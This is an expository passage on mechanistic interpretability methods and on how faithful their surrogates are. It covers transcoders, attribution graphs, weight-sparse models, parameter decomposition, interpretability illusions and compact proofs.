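A better reconstruction doesn't always come with a more useful description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained such systems on Qwen3-8B. After early gains, the descriptions became less informative about the methods the model might be using on math problems, even as reconstruction kept improving. This may be because the writer can score well by repeating the input text. A quotation may be enough to identify an activation without explaining it, a distinction reflected in the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify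 Without Explaining* (2026).

Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones. Long training this way made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, so they used it only briefly at the end.

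## Sparse layers trained to replace parts of a model

In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, the transcoder itself caused much of the damage to Pythia, before anyone wrote an explanation. Transcoders and similar layers are now among the main tools for tracing what large language models compute, so it matters how much of a model's behavior they fail to reproduce on their own.

Trained sparse layers also change what a substitution test can show. People worked out the rules behind the hand-set curve detectors and the formulas for modular addition before testing them, so a good score supported an explanation they already believed. A transcoder learns its weights in training, and researchers work out afterwards what each latent does. The latents are usually easier to interpret than the original neurons, but a good score shows only that some sparse layer can do roughly the same job, not that the model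 does it in the same way.

### The training objective

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector of activations, x, and tries to reproduce it through a wide layer that is mostly inactive:

z = ReLU(W_enc × (x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec × z + b

Here z holds the activations of the latents. In one version for GPT-2 Small, z has 32,768 numbers and x has 768. Each column of W_dec is one latent's fixed vector, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of the vectors of whichever latents are active. The classic training loss has two terms:

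loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the latents' activations)

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The second term also pushes every active latent toward zero, including those that should be strongly active. In their 2024 study of sparse autoencoders, Gao and colleagues avoided this by using TopK, which keeps only the k most active latents, so the loss needs only its first term. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their tests stopped activating altogether during training, compared with 7% in their largest autoencoder, which used countermeasures.

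A transcoder has almost the same design but a different target. *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a public collection of these layers, gives its reconstruction loss as:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ(x)‖²

The input x is what the MLP layer receives, and ŷ(x) is the transcoder's estimate of the layer's output. A transcoder therefore replaces the layer's computation, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs activations that the network has already computed. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda turned to transcoders because each latent of an ordinary sparse autoencoder typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing a circuit through the MLP layer then requires accounting for all of these neurons, which a transcoder bypasses.

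Neither loss measures whether anyone can read the latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that unreadable latents would satisfy the objective just as well. Researchers rely on sparsity to make the latents readable.

### GPT-4 at a tenth of its training compute

Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. It reconstructed the residual stream at a single point, five-sixths of the way through the network. When the researchers replaced the original stream with this reconstruction, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% as much compute.

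The same autoencoder recovers 98.2% of the loss when measured against zero ablation, the baseline that Gao and colleagues consider too lenient here. Both figures measure the same damage. If zeroing the stream raised the loss by 10, the missing 1.8% would be a rise of 0.18. That rise is small next to 10, but the later stages of training lower a model's loss only slowly, so it can undo most of their improvement.

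### Replacing every MLP layer

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, went much further and replaced all of a model's MLP layers at once. They worked at Anthropic on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial one. Their *cross-layer transcoder* has latents at every layer. Each latent reads the residual stream at its own layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and of every later one:

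a_l = JumpReLU(E_l × x_l)

ŷ_l = D_(1→l) × a_1 + D_(2→l) × a_2 + … + D_(l→l) × a_l

E_l is the matrix that computes the latents at layer l, and D_(1→l) is the matrix that carries the latents of layer 1 to the output of layer l. JumpReLU keeps a value if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The training loss is:

loss = (sum over layers of ‖y_l − ŷ_l‖²) + λ × (sum over latents of tanh(c × ‖D_i‖ × a_i))

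Here y_l is the real MLP output, a_i is the activation of latent i, ‖D_i‖ is the length of all its output vectors taken together, and λ and c are constants. tanh rises from zero and levels off at one, so a strongly active latent adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty depends mostly on how many latents are active.

The cross-layer design makes circuits shorter. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders at each layer produced a seven-step chain of latents for Copenhagen that activated one another. The cross-layer version put them all in layer 1. The shorter account is much easier to follow, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfaithful if the original model really builds up the signal step by step.

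Their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, of which about 88 were active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A transcoder for Haiku with 30 million latents, about 235 of them active per token, had an error of 21.7%.

With all the MLP layers replaced and the attention heads running as usual, the 18-layer model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The prompts were varied passages of text on which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, and including easier tokens would probably have raised the figure. Ordinary transcoders matched less often, and so did the model's own neurons with the weaker activations set to zero. But neither comparison measures how often the model would have matched with its MLP layers deleted, so the 50% can't be converted into a fraction recovered.

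The match is much worse than the reconstruction error suggests, partly because errors accumulate from layer to layer and the attention heads also compute their patterns from the altered stream. The transcoder was trained only on activations from the intact model, so by the last layer its inputs may be quite different from those it was trained on.

### Fidelity figures from 2026

*Understanding AI from the Inside* still cited the 50% match in November 2026. Several newer figures look better, but most measure something easier or different.

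The closest counterpart is in image generation, where *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders and left attention unchanged. In images generated from 10 of the test prompts, the altered model kept the overall composition, the placement of objects and the style, but lost fine detail such as textures and sharp edges. This is a substitution test, but its errors are harder to judge than those in text because people can overlook a blurred texture more easily than a wrong word.

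*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model for a 0.6-billion-parameter language model chose the same next token as the original in 98.7% of cases. The test used 50 prompts for each stage of one kind of task, so this rate isn't comparable with a 50% match rate on varied text. It would also mean little if the replacement model included error terms, because they force a match.

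Other studies report how well the sparse layers reconstruct activations. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that cross-layer transcoders typically captured 89% to 95% of the variance in an image model's activations. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) trained sparse replacements for both attention and MLP layers, and each explained more than 60% of the variance. A small reconstruction error at each layer can still change the output half the time, as it did in the 18-layer model.

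A surrogate can have a higher reconstruction error than another and still preserve the model's predictions better. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in the MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B and set the others to zero. This surrogate did badly until they passed its output through a trained linear map. With the map, its KL divergence from the original model was lower than the transcoders', although its reconstruction error remained much higher. Some of what transcoders learn apparently improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions. The comparison somewhat favors the neurons, because the researchers trained the linear map partly on KL divergence, while transcoders are normally trained only on reconstruction.

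### Adding the errors back

Since the full replacement model so often disagrees with the original, Ameisen and colleagues use a different version to study particular prompts. They build this *local replacement model* separately for each prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream.
2. At every layer and position, they record the error, meaning the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate.
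3. They run the replacement model with the recorded patterns and factors held fixed, and add each recorded error back as a constant.

If an MLP layer outputs 5.0 and the latents contribute 4.2, the constant is 0.8. With these constants added, every activation and output probability matches the original exactly. This match is not evidence that the latents explain anything, because a transcoder that always output zero would match just as well, with a constant of 5.0.

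This version fixes attention and rescaling, so a latent's input is just the sum of contributions from earlier latents, the words of the prompt and the error constants. Researchers can then calculate each contribution and draw the largest ones in a diagram called an *attribution graph*.

The errors appear in the graph as unexplained sources. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt's words through cross-layer latents, compared with 37% with ordinary transcoders. In another case, Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling, but almost all the activity on the scrambled words was error, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

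Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show the interesting part, which is how an attention head picked out that word.

### Testing the graph in the original model

Because the match proves nothing, Ameisen and colleagues treat each graph as a set of predictions. They change a latent's activation, calculate how that would change the MLP outputs the latent contributes to, insert the changed outputs into the original model and run its later layers. Then they compare the effects with the graph's predictions.

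For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the rough size of the answer. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 should therefore change the last digit but not the rough size. With these latents suppressed, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 twice. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. In both cases only the last digit changed, as the graph predicted, but the explanation for the exact digit fit only the first.

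The researchers also tested the graph more broadly, by ablating each latent in turn on 20 prompts and measuring the change in later latents. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. In another check, they made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, and compared how the effects spread. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The agreement then declined from layer to layer, and the effects could end up very different in size. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this check, even though they reconstruct activations better.

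Some of the agreement in these experiments is almost automatic. Suppose that in the graph, latent A activates latent B, which activates latent C, which makes the answer more likely. The effect of A on B is a fixed sum when attention is frozen, and the researchers also freeze it during the intervention, so suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the real test is whether C and the answer change as predicted.

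The researchers also had a lot of freedom in how they ran the interventions. They often had to set latents to negative multiples of their normal activation, because setting them to zero didn't change the answer enough. They usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. So a successful intervention is fairly good evidence that a latent pushes the output in the predicted direction, but much weaker evidence of how strongly it does so.

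### Explaining the substitute

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that an account based on a cross-layer transcoder describes the transcoder first, and applies to the original model only if the transcoder is faithful to it. Researchers judge faithfulness mainly by comparing outputs, which can't distinguish two mechanisms that always produce the same outputs.

The same paper addresses this problem with interventions on the original model. Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph showed a latent for Texas becoming active before the answer, "Austin". When they suppressed this latent, which they had found in the transcoder, and activated one for California instead, the original model answered "Sacramento". A transcoder that misdescribed the model would tend to predict effects that don't appear.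 The researchers conclude that interventions reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the latents they manipulate still belong to the transcoder.

Shabalin and Piotrowski offer a way to judge how much of the problem remains. They found that some transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons, reading from and writing to nearly the same directions. These latents accounted for 58% to 83% of all latent activity in the later layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They also responded to small changes in the input much as the real MLP layer did. The other latents mostly did not, and their weights stayed closer to their random initial values.

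When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a second transcoder from a different random start, most of its latents were different. In their largest transcoder, only 22,000 of about a million latents had a close match in the second run. They suggest that copies of neurons may be the only structure that transcoders consistently learn from the MLP layer. This fits their smaller transcoders better than their largest, where about half of the 22,000 matched latents weren't copies of neurons.

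If another training run would have produced different latents, it is hard to regard each one as a part of the model that researchers have discovered. Intervening on such a latent can still succeed, since it may point in a direction that later layers respond to. The Dallas result is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital, but weaker evidence that the model has a separate part matching the Texas latent.

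Transcoders are still useful for finding specific concepts. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent was most active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. The latents let readers identify concepts that single neurons rarely isolate, though some of these concepts may come from training the transcoder rather than from the original model.

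### Training a model with very few weights

Another way to avoid the problem is to train a readable model, so that no substitute is needed. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to follow.

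They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else mean-ablated. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on general code. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

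The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

One circuit for closing nested lists measures the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Extra text should therefore dilute the average and make a nested list look flat. When the researchers made the lists longer, the complete model did fail to close the outer bracket, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the loss of 0.15, because the researchers predicted the failure from their description of the circuit and then found it in the complete model.

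These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best ordinary models. Each circuit still took about a day to interpret by hand, and in the more complex ones, concepts were still spread over several nodes. The researchers add that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the remaining weights made sense individually, far more than in ordinary models.

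An explanation of a sparse model doesn't automatically apply to an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with layers called *bridges* that translate activations between them. They took a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark, and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. The researchers call these results preliminary. With bridges, the sparse model is again a trained substitute for the ordinary one, so the original difficulty returns.

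### Splitting up the original weights

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, instead divide the weights that a model already has. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, worked on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each of its 24 weight matrices, leaving out those that convert tokens to vectors and back, as a sum of simple pieces:

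W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each piece measures how far the incoming activations point along one direction, v, and writes a proportional amount along another direction, u. The pieces and the small remainder add up exactly to the original matrix. The model used about 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces, and needed an average of 205 at any one position in a text.

A second trained network estimates how important each piece is at each position, from 0 to 1. Bushnaq and colleagues require that removing any combination of the unimportant pieces, wholly or partly, should have little effect on the output. This is stricter than the usual test, which would remove all the unimportant pieces together and check that the output stays the same.

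Suppose one piece adds 3 to an activation and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant under the usual test. Removing only one changes the activation by 3, so both are important under the stricter condition. There are too many combinations of pieces to try them all, so training uses random combinations and ones an optimizer has chosen to do as much damage as possible.

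| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training compute for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| All pieces with zero importance removed | 2.94 | 12% |
| All pieces with importance of 0.5 or less removed | 3.02 | 8% |

The second row leaves out only the remainder, yet this still raises the loss by 0.01, to the level of a model trained with 18% less compute. The last two rows are closest to an ordinary substitution test, since the model runs on only the pieces marked as important. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their 8% to 27% favorably with the 10% for GPT-4, because they altered nearly the whole model while the autoencoder altered one point. The comparison is rough, because the two models differ enormously in size and the same percentage can correspond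 to different rises in loss.

The deliberately harmful removals did much more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination of pieces marked as unimportant, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160. A model that gave every token the same probability would score at most 10.8. Some combinations of these pieces therefore can't be removed without severe damage. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't necessarily desirable, but they don't consider the decomposition at all robust to 160 steps.

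They also compared their method with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers. Their pieces raised the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active parts. Much of this advantage came from the training objective, since they had trained the pieces to preserve the model's output and the transcoders to reconstruct each layer. When they matched the objectives, the pieces no longer did better in every comparison, but they still did better on tests they hadn't been trained for.

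The method used about the same number of pieces even when given up to four times as many as in the main experiment, whereas larger transcoders keep splitting latents into narrower ones. This makes it more plausible that the pieces reflect divisions in the model itself. The objection about substitutes is also weaker here, because the pieces are made of the model's own weights. It still applies to the network that estimates their importance, which was also trained rather than written by a person, and which determines which 205 pieces appear in an explanation.

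## Replacements that match on familiar inputs and fail on others

Most of the stand-ins so far were tested on inputs similar to those used to build them. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, simplified parts of small transformers and then tested the original and simplified versions on a kind of input new to both.

### A bracket-matching model with fewer dimensions

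They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] { } )", with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. Each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open. The models seem to find that open bracket in two steps. The first layer works out the depth at each position, which is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. The second layer's only attention head then attends to the latest opening bracket at the current depth. After "( [ ]", the depth is 1 and the latest opening bracket at depth 1 is "(", so the next closing bracket has to be ")".

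This head compares queries and keys, which are vectors of 32 numbers each. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors in two ways and left the rest of the model unchanged. In one version, they used 1,000 training strings to find the directions along which the queries and keys varied most, and kept only those directions. In the other, they grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the center of the nearest cluster. The head then computed its attention pattern from the simplified vectors.

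The models were scored on closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets. The original models got all of these right on held-out strings similar to the training strings, and nearly all on strings with new arrangements of opening and closing brackets. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, they got about 75% right.

With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time when the arrangement of brackets was familiar and only their types had changed. On new arrangements, its predictions differed from the original's considerably more often, even though the original was still almost always right. Clustering produced the same kind of gap. The study didn't include a deletion baseline, but without this head the model could hardly match brackets so far apart.

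### What the simplified copy lost

The strongest directions in the queries and keys carry fairly coarse information, including whether the depth is odd or even. This was usually enough on familiar strings. When the simplified head went wrong on new arrangements, it usually attended to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. It still distinguished odd from even depths but blurred the difference between, say, depths 3 and 5.

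The simplification method makes this kind of loss likely because it ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them in the fitting data. Suppose the model uses some direction only to tell depths above ten apart. No training string goes that deep, so the vectors don't vary along that direction, and the method discards it first. Friedman and colleagues suspect that something like this happened, because a version with eight dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded.

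Fitting the simplification to a wider range of strings might narrow the gap but wouldn't necessarily close it, since a feature can matter a lot for new inputs and still account for little of the variation. Researchers also can't add kinds of input they haven't thought of.

A third simplification, which used no data, put all of the head's attention on whichever position already had the most. This copy stayed close to the original except on the deeply nested strings, where it was slightly more accurate. On those strings, the original often gave the right bracket the most attention but spread too much over other positions, and the simplification corrected this. Using the copy to predict where the original would fail would therefore have missed some of the failures.

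### Code in unfamiliar languages

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. The models had four layers with four heads each, used queries and keys of 64 numbers, and were trained on Java functions. The researchers simplified one head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original model had predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go.

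The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Cutting one head to 16 dimensions lowered agreement on these words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. This head appears to be an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Copying requires the head to attend to exactly the right position, whereas the model can often predict spaces and keywords from the nearby text.

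Some changes of input made little difference. Agreement was about the same on Java functions with deeper nesting, possibly because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next. A separate task involved translating instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. Simplified models performed equally well with a verb that had appeared in training only on its own, but slightly worse on longer sequences. These are all small models, and the researchers changed only one component at a time, so the size of the gap in a large language model is unknown.

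### Explanations for a stated range of inputs

A surrogate fitted and tested on the same kind of input can match the original for reasons that don't hold on other kinds. If one text in 10,000 is unusual in some way, a surrogate that fails on every such text can still agree with the original 99.99% of the time. A researcher would need to sample about 30,000 texts at random for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

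Small samples cause a related problem for circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes how a small circuit can match the full model on one input by coincidence but differ greatly from it on others. Adding connections may then bring the circuit closer to the model overall but worsen the match on that input. The usual scores can also rank the wrong circuit higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examined pairs of equal-sized circuits that a faithfulness score had ranked in the wrong order. In one setting, choosing by that score lowered performance on held-out inputs by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

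A reasonable reply is that an explanation doesn't have to cover every input. "On strings up to ten levels deep, this head finds the matching bracket by its depth" is a useful claim, and the head's behavior at depth 11 doesn't refute it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) defines faithfulness so that researchers can choose the inputs on which accuracy matters and accept a less accurate description elsewhere.

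Restricting an explanation to a range of inputs makes it less useful for predicting rare failures. An explanation limited to ten levels of bracket nesting doesn't cover deeper strings, where the original model starts making mistakes. The restriction also helps only if people can tell whether a new input falls within the range. They can do this for bracket strings by counting, but a claim about "ordinary web text" has no clear boundary because nobody can say exactly which texts qualify.

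Neuroscientists have had the same problem. Friedman and colleagues mention that early research on the retina used images of simple bars and grids. Later work with more natural scenes found retinal neurons that respond only when an object moves differently from its background, a behavior that experiments with still bars could not have revealed.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

If the possible inputs are finite and clearly defined, researchers can try to prove something about all of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 151 small transformers that take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention head and no MLP layers. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the models get 99.92% of them right on average.

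The explanation is short: the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. For the input 20, 23, 5, 21, the average figures give these weights:

| Number | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| 23 | 90% |
| 21 | 8% |
| 20 | 2% |
| 5 | almost 0% |

The model therefore gives 23 the highest score. The margin is narrower when the numbers are close together. With three 22s and one 23, the 23 gets only about 53% of the attention.

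A proof that the model gets at least a certain share of inputs right combines a program that calculates a number from the model's weights with a mathematical argument that, for *any* model of this design, the number can't exceed the true accuracy. A guarantee based on a wrong explanation is therefore still true, but weak, such as "at least 0%".

Gross and colleagues call this a *pessimal ablation*. Where the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the value that would do the most harm, rather than an average or a value from another input.

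Running the model on every input is also a proof, but it is long and requires no understanding. The explanation allows shortcuts. Because the output is essentially a weighted average of what the head copies, Gross and colleagues could show that the model is right on a whole set of inputs if it is right on certain simpler ones, which contain at most three different numbers. Because attention rises with the size of the number, the proof can also treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume that the most harmful of them is present.

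| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores and the path around the head, with quick limits on the errors | 2 million | 28.3% |

The last proof takes about as much calculation as the one before it, because the researchers found no comparable shortcut for checking what the head copies. The models are equally accurate in every row. A guarantee of 28.3% means only that this proof can't rule out mistakes on the other inputs.

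Shortcuts matter much more for longer inputs. Running every possible input through a model that picks the largest of 20 numbers would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The proof in the second row guarantees an average accuracy of at least 88.4% on that task and takes less than two minutes.

Because the proof works through the inputs case by case, it can also give a guarantee for any other mix of valid inputs, including one chosen by an adversary. This partly addresses the problem with the bracket models, but the second proof would give no guarantee if all the inputs came from the roughly 5% it doesn't cover.

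### Shorter proofs and looser guarantees

The proofs that use more of the explanation give weaker guarantees overall. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, because each shortcut replaces some exact calculation with a simpler description, and something is lost unless that description is perfect. But among proofs of the same kind, a more accurate explanation gives a better guarantee. For example, several of the proofs assume that attention scores depend only on the size of each number, and they gave better guarantees for models in which this was closer to being true.

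A proof therefore gets two scores, one for how close its guarantee comes to the true accuracy and one for how little calculation it takes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats these scores as measures of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, whereas substitution tests usually measure only accuracy.

The greater difficulty comes from small errors that no one can explain. The attention scores in these models come from multiplying several matrices. One pattern in the product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so approximating the product by that pattern alone causes little error. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, which made the guarantee useless.

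Suppose a calculation has 100 unrelated errors, each +0.01 or −0.01. They mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 0.1. A proof that can't show why they cancel has to allow for a total of 1. Yip and colleagues had the same problem with modular addition, where the error bound they could prove was many times the error they measured. Gross and colleagues suspect that such cancellation often has no short explanation, and suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about what typically happens instead of guarantees.

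### Proofs that tell explanations apart

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare two explanations of the same networks. They trained 100 small networks to take two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and identify the result of applying both.

Their proof uses a surrogate for the entire network, an idealized version that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it calculates how far the right answer leads the others in the idealized version, and sets a limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones:

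the real network is certainly right if: idealized lead > largest possible difference

The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs that pass. The explanation implies that the lead is the same for every input, so one run of the idealized network is enough to find it.

The average guarantee was 50.4%, but about half the networks got a guarantee close to 100% and most of the rest got 0%. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks did depart from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. Among the 55% of networks without such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds to run every input.

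An earlier explanation of these networks gave a guarantee of 0% for all 100. It correctly describes how individual neurons group the rearrangements, but doesn't specify many of the weights, so the proof has to assume their worst possible values. Its original supporters had tested it by intervening on the network's activations. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the explanation can't be true, and the results again seemed to support it. The interventions were therefore only weak evidence for the explanation. A guarantee of 0% isn't strong evidence against an explanation either, since someone might find a better way to turn it into a proof.

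People have to write such proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to produce them automatically from a *crosscoder*, a kind of sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared set of latents. The limit on the error passes from layer to layer:

error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error

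K is the most that a layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit on the total error after ten layers is 10.23. With current crosscoders, the limits are too large to guarantee anything about a whole model, though they are informative about a single MLP layer.

Much of the new error arises because several latents affect the same neuron at once. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders on a small model that writes children's stories, adding a penalty for this overlap. In one layer, keeping only the most influential latent at each neuron preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

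Even a small change to an input can make an ordinary circuit stop matching the model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) therefore uses existing neural network verification software to search for circuits that provably stay faithful across a continuous range of inputs.

### Replacing the parts of a logic solver

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues propose a test that is less strict about rare inputs but stricter about intermediate steps. They trained a two-layer transformer on logic puzzles, each with ten conditions on up to five true-or-false variables, such as "A or B" and "B or not C". The model had to predict whether any choice of values satisfies all ten conditions, and it was right 99.76% of the time.

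Their explanation divides the model into three steps:

1. The first layer reads the text and builds a list of the conditions.
2. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to whether particular choices of values satisfy the list. Five variables allow 32 choices.
3. The output is "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

To compare this with the network, the researchers wrote functions that translate activations into symbols, such as a list of conditions, and symbols back into typical activations. A valid explanation then has to meet four requirements, each with a low rate of error:

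- *Each step alone, inside:* given the network's own state before a step, the explanation predicts the state after it.
- *All steps so far, inside:* starting from the text, the explanation predicts the network's state after every step.
- *Each step alone, replaced:* putting the explanation in place of one step leaves the final answer unchanged.
- *All steps so far, replaced:* putting it in place of everything up to a given point leaves the final answer unchanged.

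Even if each step meets its own requirements, the steps together may not meet the joint ones. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on every input.

Palumbo and colleagues tried two descriptions of the 34 neurons. The simple one lists the choices of values that activate each neuron. The detailed one uses a decision tree, which allows for choices that make a neuron less active. The error rates below are the upper limits of 95% confidence intervals.

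| Test | Simple description | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: predicted state is wrong | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Step 1 replaced: answer changes | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Step 2: predicted state is wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Step 2 replaced: answer changes | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Steps 1 and 2 replaced: answer changes | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Step 3 replaced: answer changes | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| All three replaced: answer changes | 0.3% | 1.3% |

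The simple description is wrong about the neurons on nearly a third of the puzzles, yet replacing the neurons with it changes the answer on only 0.3%. The detailed description predicts the neurons better but preserves the answer less well. Someone who compared only the answers would therefore have chosen the description that is less accurate about the neurons. This can happen because one active neuron is enough to produce the output, so a mistake about one neuron often doesn't change the answer.

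Replacing more of the network also did less damage than replacing step 1 alone. With only step 1 replaced, the researchers had to translate its list of conditions back into activations for the second layer, using only typical values. When they also replaced step 2, its replacement could use the list directly. The 4.2% therefore seems to come mostly from the translation, not from a mistake about what the first layer does.

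The translation can also make an explanation look better than it is. When the explanation predicted that a neuron would be active, the surrogate set it to 2, well above the 0.5 that the researchers counted as active. Without this exaggeration, replacing steps 1 and 2 changed 13.5% of the answers with the simple description and 24.9% with the detailed one. Part of the good result therefore came from giving the rest of the network a clearer signal than the explanation specifies.

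All these puzzles came from the same random process as the training puzzles, so low error rates on them don't rule out the kind of failure Friedman and colleagues found.

Palumbo and colleagues also applied the four requirements to the account of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues, who had tested their replacements only one at a time. The account passed, with no mismatches on the test inputs and an upper limit of 0.03% on the error rate. For the middle step, however, Palumbo and colleagues counted two internal states as equal whenever they had the same effect on what follows. When they instead rounded the numbers in those states to one decimal place and compared them directly, the error rate was 100%.

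## Causal scrubbing of a parenthesis classifier

Palumbo and colleagues had to translate their explanation's predictions back into activations before the rest of the network could use them. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the nonprofit AI safety lab Redwood Research, introduced a test that avoids this step because it doesn't require a surrogate. If two inputs are equivalent under an explanation, the network's real activation on one should work equally well for the other. The researchers swap activations between inputs wherever the explanation allows and measure how much the loss rises.

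### From an explanation to a set of swaps

The method starts with a hypothesis, which has three pieces:

1. A diagram of the model's computation, with arrows from each part to the parts that use its output. Researchers may redraw it, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as it still gives the same output for every input in the dataset.
2. A simpler diagram that people can read. Each step in it computes a feature of the input, such as "the first number is greater than 3".
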